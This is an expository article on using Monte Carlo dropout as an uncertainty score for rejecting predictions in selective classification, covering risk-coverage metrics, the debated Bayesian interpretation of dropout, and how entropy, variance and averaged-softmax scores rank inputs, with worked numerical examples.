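# Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian approximations as rejection scores

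## Rejecting inputs by a score, and what random dropout passes add

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) estimates how uncertain a neural network's prediction is. It runs one input through the network many times, switching off a different random set of internal units each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) introduced it as a way to approximate Bayesian inference with little computation. Bayesian inference keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights, whereas ordinary training keeps a single value for each weight.

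An uncertainty estimate can help decide which predictions to discard. For example, a post office that sorts letters by machine, a case Gal and Ghahramani mention, could pass doubtful zip codes to a clerk. To do this, it needs a score that ranks the envelopes from safest to riskiest. The largest probability in an ordinary classifier's output already provides such a score without extra computation. MC dropout can take dozens of runs per input, so it is worth using for this purpose only if it produces a better ranking.

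### Selective classifiers, coverage and risk

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They define a selective classifier as a classifier f, which assigns a class to every input, paired with a selection function g, which outputs 1 where the system should answer and 0 where it should decline. In practice, g usually compares a confidence score with a threshold.

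Coverage is the fraction of inputs the selective classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and with a useful score it also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at each level of coverage.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, drew this curve for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network misclassified about 29% of all 10,000 test images, but only about 6% of the half with the highest confidence. A perfect score would rank every error below every correct prediction, so risk would reach zero at 71% coverage.

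A smaller example shows how to reduce the curve to a single number. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, seven right and three wrong, and we rank them by two scores. In each row of the table, we accept one more prediction, starting with the most confident.

| Coverage | Score A: prediction added | Score A: selective risk | Score B: prediction added | Score B: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
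| 10% | right | 0 | right | 0 |
| 20% | right | 0 | wrong | 0.500 |
| 30% | right | 0 | right | 0.333 |
| 40% | right | 0 | right | 0.250 |
| 50% | right | 0 | right | 0.200 |
| 60% | wrong | 0.167 | right | 0.167 |
| 70% | right | 0.143 | wrong | 0.286 |
| 80% | right | 0.125 | right | 0.250 |
| 90% | wrong | 0.222 | right | 0.222 |
| 100% | wrong | 0.300 | wrong | 0.300 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes it as the arithmetic mean of the risks at evenly spaced coverages, which here is the mean of each risk column. Lower values are better. Score A has an AURC of 0.096 and Score B has 0.251. The best possible order, with the three errors in the last three places, gives 0.065, and a random order gives 0.300 on average. Some papers integrate the curve slightly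 differently, so AURC values are safest to compare within one study.

Error-detection AUROC uses the same ranking to measure how often a randomly chosen correct prediction gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven correct and three wrong predictions make 21 such pairs. Score A ranks the correct prediction higher in 19 of them, for an AUROC of 0.905, and Score B does so in 13, for 0.619. A random order gets 0.5 on average.

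AURC and AUROC rank the scores the same way but penalise mistakes differently. In Score B's ranking, swapping the most confident error, in second place, with the correct prediction above it raises AURC by 0.100. Swapping the error in seventh place with the correct prediction above it raises AURC by only 0.017. Either swap lowers AUROC by the same amount, one pair out of 21. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC because a few very confident errors can dominate it. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs rather than accepted inputs, which changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets.

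Traub and colleagues also point out that AUROC ignores the classifier's accuracy, so a method can lose accuracy and still score well if its errors are easy to spot. The conflict largely goes away when accuracy is equal. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models of the same accuracy, one model's risk-coverage curve dominates the other's exactly when its ROC curve does. Averaging many MC dropout runs can change the predicted class, and with it the accuracy, so a lower AURC may come from better predictions, better ordering, or both.

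### Why a badly calibrated score can still reject well

The calculation above did not use the numerical values of the scores. Suppose Score A ran from 0.99 for the top prediction down to 0.90 for the bottom one. Read as probabilities, these values are far too high for a classifier that is right 70% of the time. They are badly calibrated, meaning that stated confidence does not match how often the classifier is right. The selective classifier still performs just as well, because a threshold of 0.945 accepts the same top five predictions, all of which are right. Conversely, a score that assigns 0.7 to every input is perfectly calibrated for this classifier but useless for rejection, because it cannot distinguish between inputs.

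Rabanser and Papernot (2025) note in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that any recalibration preserving the order of the scores leaves the same inputs accepted at every coverage, so selective accuracy does not change. Evidence that MC dropout improves calibration is therefore not enough to establish that it improves rejection.

MC dropout has to outperform softmax response, a score that needs only one ordinary run of the network. The network's last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax response is the largest of these numbers.

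If softmax outputs were the true class probabilities, no score could do better than the largest softmax probability. A prediction with a true probability of 0.8 is wrong 20% of the time, so ranking inputs by their largest probability would rank them by their chance of error. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, describes the corresponding rule from Chow's work, which is to answer when the largest probability exceeds a threshold set by the penalty for declining. Real softmax outputs are not the true probabilities, and Rabanser notes that they can be overconfident on ambiguous or unrecognisable inputs. However, overconfidence harms rejection only where it puts inputs in the wrong order.

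Geifman and El-Yaniv knew of no rigorous explanation for why softmax response (the largest class probability) works, but they offered an observation. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the units that respond strongly to a true "8" respond much more weakly when the network mistakes another digit for an "8", and the weaker response carries through to the output. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a study of cervical screening images, still treats softmax response as the standard baseline.

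Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method, divides every logit by the same constant, which can change how inputs rank by their largest probability when there are three or more classes. For example, if one input has probabilities of 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185, and another has 0.51, 0.49 and almost zero, dividing the logits by two lowers the first input's largest probability to 0.48 and the second's to about 0.50, which reverses their order. In practice the effect is small. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the distance from perfect ordering largely unchanged. They argue that a real improvement in ordering needs a score that adds new information about each input. Repeated random runs might provide that information.

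### Dropout in training, and dropout left on

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit chance patterns in its training data. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava, Krizhevsky and colleagues (2012) omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5 each time they presented a training example. A unit then cannot depend on particular other units being present, so it has to be useful alongside many different combinations of them.

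In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) describe the procedure as sampling a "thinned" network, made up of the units that remain. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ possible thinned networks, all sharing one set of weights. Each training example updates one randomly sampled thinned network. The dropout rate is the probability that a unit is set to zero. Srivastava and colleagues instead use p for the probability of keeping a unit, so their p of 0.8 is a dropout rate of 0.2.

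The standard practice is to turn dropout off at test time. All units stay on, and the network's outgoing weights shrink to compensate. If a unit has an output of 2, an outgoing weight of 3 and a 50% chance of being kept, it contributes 6 half the time and 0 the other half during training, which averages to 3. At test time, halving the weight to 1.5 makes the contribution 3 every time. Many implementations instead scale up the outputs of the kept units during training, which has the same effect. With dropout off, the network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Because the network has many nonlinear layers, this output only approximates the average over all the thinned networks.

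MC dropout keeps silencing units at random at test time instead of using the approximation. Each run, called a stochastic pass, uses the same trained weights but silences a new random set of units. Any network trained with dropout can be used this way without retraining. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, so using more of them need not take longer, although it does require more computation.

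Srivastava and colleagues had already tested whether averaging such passes improves accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they needed about 50 passes to match the error rate of the single deterministic run. Further passes gave a slight improvement, well within one standard deviation. Averaging did little for the predictions on that dataset, so the benefit of running many passes has to come from identifying which predictions to trust.

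Gal and Ghahramani trained a small image network on MNIST with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer, then showed it twelve images of the digit 1, each rotated further than the one before. For every image they plotted the outputs of 100 stochastic passes. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. On the upright digit, the logits for class 1 stayed well clear of those for the other classes in all the passes. On the images in the middle, the logits for different classes overlapped, and the softmax output for a class could land almost anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on which units had dropped out. The example covers only one digit. If a rotated 1 still counts as a 1, the network mislabelled seven images, and the experiment does not measure how many of those errors a threshold on the spread would have caught.

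### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the hope behind the method

The usual explanation of why spread should matter divides uncertainty into two kinds. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, call the noise inherent in the observations aleatoric, and the uncertainty about the model, which enough data would remove, epistemic. A roulette player who knows exactly how a wheel behaves still has aleatoric uncertainty about where the ball will land next, and watching more spins will not reduce it. A player who faces several wheels without knowing how any of them works, an example from *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), also has epistemic uncertainty, which watching can reduce. For a digit classifier, a scrawl that half of all writers would mean as a 1 and half as a 7 creates aleatoric uncertainty, while a digit in a script missing from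 the training data creates epistemic uncertainty.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not clear-cut. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of measurements, since measuring an extra feature of the input can remove some of it. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have used each word for several different mathematical quantities, and that a model's own uncertainty need not track its accuracy. The second problem is more serious for rejection, because selective risk measures accuracy.

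Far from its training data, a network extrapolates more or less arbitrarily. If it happens to produce a large logit, softmax turns that into a probability near 1, and softmax response ranks the input among the safest. Gal and Ghahramani argue that this high output is unjustified, since many other functions would have fitted the training data and would extrapolate differently. The hope behind MC dropout is that its stochastic passes behave like a sample of those functions. If they do, they will disagree on such inputs, and we can use their disagreement to detect errors that we would miss with a single pass.

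Suppose that in five stochastic passes a network gives the class "5" probabilities of 0.60, 0.58, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.59 on one image, and 0.98, 0.05, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.97 on another. The first image gets a middling probability in every pass, so its uncertainty looks aleatoric. On the second, each pass gives a probability near 0 or 1 but the results conflict, which looks epistemic. An ordinary run on the second image might well return 0.97, and softmax response would then accept it, even though the variation across stochastic passes is a reason to reject it.

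But both images have the same average, 0.60. Taking the average is enough to remove the unwarranted 0.97, without measuring disagreement. If 0.60 is about right in both cases, the two predictions are equally likely to be wrong, so a score based only on disagreement would accept the first image too readily. Disagreement improves on the average only if, among inputs with the same average, those with more disagreement are wrong more often.

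The name MC dropout covers more than one rejection score. Geifman and El-Yaniv, who were early to use MC dropout for rejection, use the variance of the predicted class's output over the passes. Rabanser's thesis uses the largest class probability after averaging the passes. These two scores can rank the same inputs differently. Geifman and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet reported conclusive evidence on how softmax response, MC dropout and similar signals compare. The empirical questions are whether any score built from stochastic passes catches more errors than softmax response at the same coverage, and whether any gain comes from the disagreement between passes or from averaging them.

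## Theory: how far dropout approximates a Bayesian posterior

Stochastic passes behave like a sample of plausible functions only to the extent that dropout resembles Bayesian inference. Gal and Ghahramani argue that ordinary dropout training performs a standard kind of approximate inference, with no change to the network or its loss. Later work disputes how good the approximation is, and some of it disputes whether dropout is Bayesian at all.

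### A distribution over weights

A Bayesian treatment of a network begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before training. Gal and Ghahramani use a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior centred on zero. The training data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. The ideal prediction for a new input averages the predictions of all possible weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability.

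Gal and Ghahramani derive this setup from the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its covariance function specifies how strongly the outputs at any two inputs vary together. Gal and Ghahramani define the covariance function as an average over infinitely many random hidden units, then approximate that average with K sampled units. This gives a network with K hidden units and random weights, and stacking such layers gives what they call a deep Gaussian process.

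Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network. Variational inference approximates it by searching a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical.

The family in Gal and Ghahramani's argument consists of weight matrices whose columns randomly become zero. Each layer has a matrix M of ordinary numbers. To draw a random weight matrix, they multiply each column of M by its own random variable, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A column holds all the weights leaving one unit of the layer below, so zeroing the column is the same as dropping the unit. Their p is therefore the probability of keeping a unit. Below, we call that probability k and use p for the dropout rate, so k = 1 − p.

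### Why dropout training fits this distribution

Variational inference now has to find the matrices M that bring the approximate posterior, q, closest to the exact one. Measuring the distance directly would require the exact posterior, but minimising the following quantity gives the same answer:

(average over q of the negative log-likelihood of the training data) + KL(q, prior)

The first term is small when the random networks fit the training labels. The second is small when q stays near the prior, which discourages overfitting.

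The first term is a sum over the N training examples, and each part of the sum is an average over every possible pattern of dropped units. Gal and Ghahramani estimate each average by running the example through the network once with a random pattern and taking minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The estimate is noisy but correct on average. In classification it is also the usual training loss, and dropout training already uses a new random pattern for each example.

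For the second term, they derive an approximation proportional to the sum of the squared entries of M. Many practitioners already add such a penalty, known as weight decay, to keep weights small. Matching the two penalties links the weight-decay coefficient λ to the prior:

λ = k l² / (2τN)

Here 1/l² is the variance of the prior on each weight, and τ is the precision (one over the variance) of the noise in regression. In classification, τ is 1. With a suitable l, the variational objective becomes the loss of an ordinary network trained with dropout and weight decay, which is why the method works on already trained networks.

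The equation also means that anyone who picks a weight-decay coefficient picks a prior, perhaps unknowingly. With 50,000 training images, a keep probability of 0.5 and a λ of 0.0001, l² is 20 and the prior standard deviation of a weight is about 0.22. With 100,000 images and the same settings, l² is 40 and the standard deviation is about 0.16. Keeping the prior fixed as the dataset grows requires reducing λ in inverse proportion to the number of images.

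### What the passes estimate

At test time q replaces the posterior, and each stochastic pass uses one set of weights drawn from q. The average output of T passes estimates the predictive mean. In regression, the variance of the T outputs plus 1/τ for noise estimates the predictive variance. If three passes return 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 and τ is 10, the mean is 2.0 and the variance is 0.027 + 0.1, or about 0.13. The noise term is the same for every input, so any difference in variance between inputs comes from the passes.

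Running more passes makes these estimates more precise, but they converge on the mean and variance under q, so extra passes cannot correct any difference between q and the exact posterior. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) say in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that this difference will be small only if the chosen family contains a good approximation and training finds it. They add that a distribution over weights only needs to be good in its effect on predictions.

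### The spread from one linear layer

A single linear layer is simple enough to work out the spread exactly. Its output is a sum of terms, each a weight wᵢ times an activation aᵢ. With dropout rate p, and kept units scaled up by 1/(1 − p), each term equals wᵢaᵢ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero with probability p. The mean of the term is still wᵢaᵢ. The mean of its square is (wᵢaᵢ)²/(1 − p), and subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of (wᵢaᵢ)² × p/(1 − p). Units drop out independently, so the variances add up:

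variance of the output = p/(1 − p) × Σ(wᵢaᵢ)²

Suppose the terms are 2, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 6, so the variance is 0.67 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 6 at a rate of 0.5. At a rate of 0.5, the eight dropout patterns give outputs of 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 8, which do have a variance of 6. The mean is 4 at either rate, but the higher rate makes the variance nine times as large.

The variance also depends on how the output is divided among the network's units. At a dropout rate of 0.5, an output that equals 4 with dropout off has a variance of 16 if one unit contributes all of it, but a variance of 4 if four units contribute 1 each. Two inputs may therefore differ in spread because different numbers of units respond to them, even if the training data contains equally good evidence about both.

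The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. Data affect the spread only through the weights and activations that training produces.

### Does the spread shrink with more data?

A Bayesian posterior normally narrows as evidence accumulates. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) reports that Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout posterior does not. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove a version of this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If we duplicate every training example, the average loss stays the same for any setting of the weights, so training with the same dropout rate and weight decay has the same solution. The dropout posterior is therefore equally wide whether the training data contain each observation once or a thousand times.

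Their second example is a linear network that estimates the mean of a single quantity by adding up d identical units. With dropout rate p, the standard deviation of its output is the predicted mean multiplied by √(p/((1 − p)d)). For 100 units and a rate of 0.5, the multiplier is 0.1, so a prediction of 10 has a standard deviation of 1 after ten observations and still has one of 1 after ten million. If each observation has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary standard error of the mean would fall from 0.32 to 0.0003. The formula can also give too little spread, since a prediction of zero has a standard deviation of zero even after one observation.

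Foong and colleagues point out that the duplication argument assumes a fixed weight-decay coefficient, whereas a fixed prior requires less weight decay as the dataset grows. This weakens the argument as a criticism of the theory. The linear example still counts against the theory, because its ratio of spread to mean is the same for any amount of weight decay. Osband and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on a simple regression task, and its spread did not converge as they added data.

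A more direct reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) notes that ordinary MC dropout fits only the matrices M, while the user sets the rate in advance. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept that fixing the rate is a flaw. A network can then reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and very small weights cannot fit the data. They say the rate has to fall to zero as the amount of data grows without limit.

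Concrete dropout therefore fits a rate for each layer to the variational objective. The KL term now includes a part that depends on the rate alone, proportional to minus its entropy:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at a dropout rate of 0.5, so the entropy term pushes the rate towards 0.5. But this term is divided by the dataset size N, so as the dataset grows, fitting the labels dominates and pushes the rate down.

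Gradient descent cannot adjust the dropout rate through switches that are either 0 or 1, because a tiny change in the rate usually leaves a switch unchanged. Gal and colleagues replace each switch with a random number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to one or the other. This number changes smoothly with the rate, so training can adjust the rate together with the weights.

They tested this on points scattered around a straight line, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The fitted dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 training points, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. As the data increased, epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value.

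So Osband's objection holds for a fixed rate, but not for every form of dropout. Concrete dropout answers it only partly, though. In the linear-layer formula, moving the rate from 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4 reduces the factor p/(1 − p) from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.67, whereas the variance of a sample mean would fall by a factor of 1,000 over the same increase in data. This comparison is rough, because the weights also change and a network of this size has far more than one quantity to learn. Osband and colleagues note that Concrete dropout has no guarantee on how fast it converges or how far it remains from exact inference. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds that Concrete dropout still describes uncertainty with one rate per layer, while other methods fit a distribution for each weight.

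### Is the dropout distribution a posterior?

Another criticism concerns the shape of q, whatever its width. Dropout sets a weight to exactly zero in a large share of passes, which has probability zero under a Gaussian prior. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) shows that this mismatch leaves the KL divergence in the original argument undefined, so strictly speaking it cannot be minimised.

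Gal and Ghahramani had anticipated the problem by replacing each exact value with a very narrow Gaussian. Gal's 2016 thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, instead restricts the weights to a finite grid of values. Hron and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same objective. As the Gaussians narrow, the divergence grows without limit, but subtracting a quantity that is the same for every candidate q leaves a finite remainder. This remainder has the same gradients as the loss people already use, so dropout training is unaffected. But it is not a true divergence, and it no longer gives the usual lower bound on the probability of the data. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why practitioners have to choose the prior's settings by trial and error on validation data.

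In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) go further and call the method "essentially non-Bayesian". If a model has two weights, fitted at 3 and 2, and each can drop out separately, the dropout posterior consists of the four points (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0) (ignoring rescaling). At a dropout rate of 0.5, a quarter of the passes use (0, 0), however poorly it fits the data. Training can move the first point, but the other three are always that point with one or both weights set to zero.

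They tested the idea on a regression problem with ten weights, where a formula gives the exact posterior, a single ten-dimensional Gaussian. Dropout replaces this Gaussian with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 isolated points, none of which matches the weights that generated the data. The true model therefore has zero probability under q, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior is infinite. Several Gaussian approximations had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2 on the same problem.

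The infinite divergence does not by itself mean that dropout's predictions are poor. A hundred draws from the exact posterior would also be isolated points that miss the true weights, and their average prediction could still be excellent. Where dropout places its points is a more serious problem. Gal and Ghahramani describe their q as highly multimodal, meaning that it has many separate peaks, but Le Folgoc and colleagues reply that dropout produces these peaks even when the exact posterior has only one. When the exact posterior does have several, dropout cannot place its points on them independently. Part of the disagreement between passes therefore comes from the method and carries no information about what the data leave uncertain.

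They propose another reading, in which dropout changes the model instead of approximating its posterior. The random switches become part of the prior, expressing a belief that many weights are zero. Training finds a single best value for each weight and never uses the data to update the switches. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) derives a similar result from a model that includes random switching in how the network makes predictions. Maximising a lower bound on that model's posterior gives the same data term as variational dropout, and a Gaussian prior again gives weight decay. Dropout training does match the variational objective, but the same loss also follows from models in which the switches do not represent uncertainty about the weights.

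### Uncertainty between and beyond the training data

Rejection depends only on how inputs are ranked, so the spread of the dropout predictions needs to be wider on inputs that the training data covers less well. Foong and colleagues studied the simplest case, inputs that lie between two clusters of training data.

In a network with one hidden layer, dropout provably cannot represent extra uncertainty between two clusters of data. By the linear-layer formula, the output variance is a sum of squared hidden-unit activations with positive multipliers. Each activation is a ReLU, which is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it, so its square is flat and then curves upwards. A sum of such curves with positive multipliers is convex, which means that between two points it never rises above the straight line joining its values there. If the variance is 0.01 at one cluster and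 0.04 at the other, it cannot exceed 0.04 anywhere on the line between them. A different prior or better training cannot change this. The theorem holds when dropout is not applied to the inputs, and it concerns the raw output, before any softmax.

The exact posterior does not have this limitation. On a two-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of data, Foong and colleagues compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they treat as the gold standard. Both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than near them, whereas MC dropout gave no more uncertainty there than at the data.

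Foong and colleagues also prove that a second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle, because dropout can then come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean and variance function. In their experiments, however, optimizing the training objective did not lead to those solutions. Between the clusters, the standard deviation from dropout was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help.

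One experiment by Foong and colleagues comes close to testing ranking. They started with five labelled points from a naval propulsion dataset with 14 input variables, then labelled the point with the highest predictive variance and retrained, repeating this 50 times. If the variance is useful, the points it selects should be more informative than random ones. Compared with random selection, this method reduced the test error of a Gaussian process from 0.12 to 0.04. For MC dropout, it raised the error from 0.22 to 0.69 with one hidden layer and lowered it slightly, from 0.43 to 0.38, with three. They found that dropout failed to lower its uncertainty in clusters it had already sampled heavily, which is Osband's objection applied to individual regions. They chose this dataset because they had already seen the approach fail on it, so the result shows that dropout variance can rank inputs badly,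 but not how often it does.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, ran a similar comparison that also covers inputs outside the training range. They generated data from a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve and left out all training points between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted a Gaussian process, a Bayesian network and a dropout network to 15, 50 or 150 points. The Bayesian network had two hidden layers, and they sampled its weights by a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

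All three models fitted the curve better with more data. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network had wider 95% intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere and were sometimes narrower away from the data than near it. When Djupskås and colleagues increased the noise in the observations, the dropout intervals widened, but by about the same amount in every region.

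The pattern held in two dimensions, where the training data had a circular hole. The dropout network had large errors inside the hole but no extra variance there. Variance would therefore have given little basis for rejecting those predictions before the accurate ones outside it.

Training the dropout network from different random starting weights changed its predictions, but its variance stayed flat. Pooling the passes of several such networks produced wider intervals where data were missing, because the predictions of separately trained networks differ most there. The pooled intervals looked even more like the Bayesian ones when the networks had trained without dropout. The useful variation in this experiment came mainly from retraining, which takes far more computation than extra passes through one network.

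The experiments use small regression problems with smooth curves, which suit a Gaussian process, and do not include classification. Djupskås and colleagues tuned their settings once and kept them fixed, so they did not test whether a fitted rate would have changed the result. Keeping weight decay constant as the dataset grows from 15 to 150 points also changes the prior that the theory implies. The dropout network and the Bayesian network used different activation functions, so not every difference between them is due to dropout. Djupskås and colleagues conclude that the method needs further experiments before anyone rejects it outright. Still, their results agree with those of Foong and colleagues, who used other data and tried several depths.

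### Posterior quality and error ranking

A poor posterior can still rank inputs well, as a badly calibrated confidence score can, so the quality of the approximation doesn't determine how well MC dropout rejects errors. For example, if the variances were ten times too small on every input, the order of rejection would be unchanged. Dropout could also rank inputs well for reasons unrelated to Bayesian inference. If difficult images activate a few units strongly and easy ones activate many units weakly, the linear-layer formula gives the difficult images more variance.

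Even an exact posterior can rank errors badly. It describes uncertainty about the weights of a given model, but Le Folgoc and colleagues point out that prediction error also comes from mismatch between the model and the world. If we fit a straight line to ten thousand points on a curve, the exact posterior over the line's parameters will be very narrow. The largest errors will be where the curve is furthest from the line, and the posterior variance does not show where they are. If the model and prior were both correct, ranking by the largest class probability under the exact posterior would be the best available rule, but nobody can guarantee that for a deep network.

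Benchmark results are another reason not to infer performance from theory. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that Bayesian networks have consistently done worse than deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. It attributes this partly to approximations that explore only one region of the posterior, so the comparison is not evidence against exact inference. Foong and colleagues accept that approximate Bayesian networks have been useful in a range of tasks, but leave open how much of that usefulness comes from resembling the exact posterior.

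## Theory: how random passes become a rejection score

A selective classifier needs one number per input, whether or not its stochastic passes resemble draws from a Bayesian posterior. Some scores depend only on the average of the passes, while others measure only how much the passes differ.

### Five scores from the same passes

Suppose we run an input through the network T times, and pass t gives class c the probability pₜ(c). (From here on, p stands for a class probability, not for the dropout rate.) The average over the passes is

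p̄(c) = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(c)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest average, which we call c*. The averaged softmax score is that largest average, p̄(c*). The predictive variance measures how much the probability of the same class moves from pass to pass:

predictive variance = (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ(c*) − p̄(c*))²

Some studies use its square root, the standard deviation, which ranks inputs in the same order.

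The other three scores use entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the classes

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, ln K for K classes, when every class has the same share. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base 2 it is the bit (one nat is about 1.44 bits). We can take the entropy of the average, or the average of the entropies:

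predictive entropy = H(p̄)

expected entropy = (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Rearranging the last line gives the identity that links the three:

predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Total uncertainty is usually interpreted as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If we knew the right weights, only the entropy of their pass would remain, and expected entropy averages that entropy over the passes. Mutual information is then how much we expect learning the right weights to reduce uncertainty about the label. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls this entropy-based approach arguably the most common in machine learning.

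Mutual information also equals the average KL divergence from each pass to the mean of the passes. The divergence for one pass is −H(pₜ) − Σ pₜ(c) ln p̄(c), and the second term averages to H(p̄) over the passes. Mutual information is therefore never negative, and is zero only when all the passes give identical probabilities.

### Three inputs, two rejection orders

A two-class example shows how far the scores can differ. Four passes each give the predicted class a probability of 0.55 on input A. They give 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.35 on input B, and 0.90 every time on input C. The entropies in the table are in nats.

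| Score | A | B | C | Rejected first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged softmax score | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.90 | A |
| Predictive entropy | 0.688 | 0.456 | 0.325 | A |
| Expected entropy | 0.688 | 0.204 | 0.325 | A |
| Predictive variance | 0 | 0.077 | 0 | B |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.252 | 0 | B |

The two disagreement scores reject B and keep A, even though A's prediction is close to a coin toss. They cannot distinguish A from C because the passes agree perfectly on both. Expected entropy rejects A first but wrongly ranks B as the safest of the three, because three of B's four passes are nearly certain and the score does not reflect that the fourth contradicts them.

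If the averages are right, the predictions on A, B and C are wrong with probabilities of 0.45, 0.17 and 0.10. Rejecting A leaves B and C, with a mean error of 0.135. Rejecting B leaves A and C, with a mean error of 0.275, about twice as high at the same coverage.

### Why the average should set the order

The result does not depend on the numbers in the example. As with softmax response, if the probabilities are correct, ranking inputs by their largest averaged probability ranks them by their chance of error, 1 − p̄(c*). The expected selective risk is the mean chance of error over the accepted inputs. If a classifier accepts an input with an error probability of 0.45 and rejects another with 0.17, swapping them lowers the expected risk and leaves coverage unchanged. Accepting inputs from the highest averaged softmax score to the lowest leaves no such swap, so this order gives the lowest expected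 risk at every coverage and therefore the lowest expected AURC.

This is Chow's rule applied to averaged probabilities. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves more generally that, for a fixed target risk, the best selection function accepts every input whose expected loss is below a threshold, rejects every input above it, and accepts a random share of those exactly at it.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, connect the rule to the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They start from a loss, which is the penalty for a prediction once the label is known. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of predicting with the average. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if we knew the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. Each loss gives its own three scores:

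| Loss | Total | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | predictive entropy | mutual information |
| Brier score (squared error) | 1 − Σ p̄(c)² | variance over passes, summed over classes |
| Zero-one (counts errors) | 1 − p̄(c*) | average of max pₜ − pₜ(c*) |

Entropy and variance thus come from the same construction with different losses, and the averaged softmax score corresponds to zero-one loss, which counts errors. For input B, the total under zero-one loss is 0.17, of which 0.095 is aleatoric and 0.075 is epistemic. The epistemic part comes entirely from the fourth pass, the only one that favours the other class. This part is zero whenever all passes favour the same class, however much their probabilities vary.

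Hofman and colleagues prove that the expected area under a curve of loss against rejection is smallest when inputs are ranked by expected loss. The best score is therefore total uncertainty under the loss the user cares about. That score is 1 − p̄(c*) for selective risk, which counts errors, and predictive entropy for log loss. Many papers evaluate aleatoric and epistemic scores with rejection curves, which Hofman and colleagues call somewhat questionable because neither score is designed for that task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also argues for matching the uncertainty measure to the loss.

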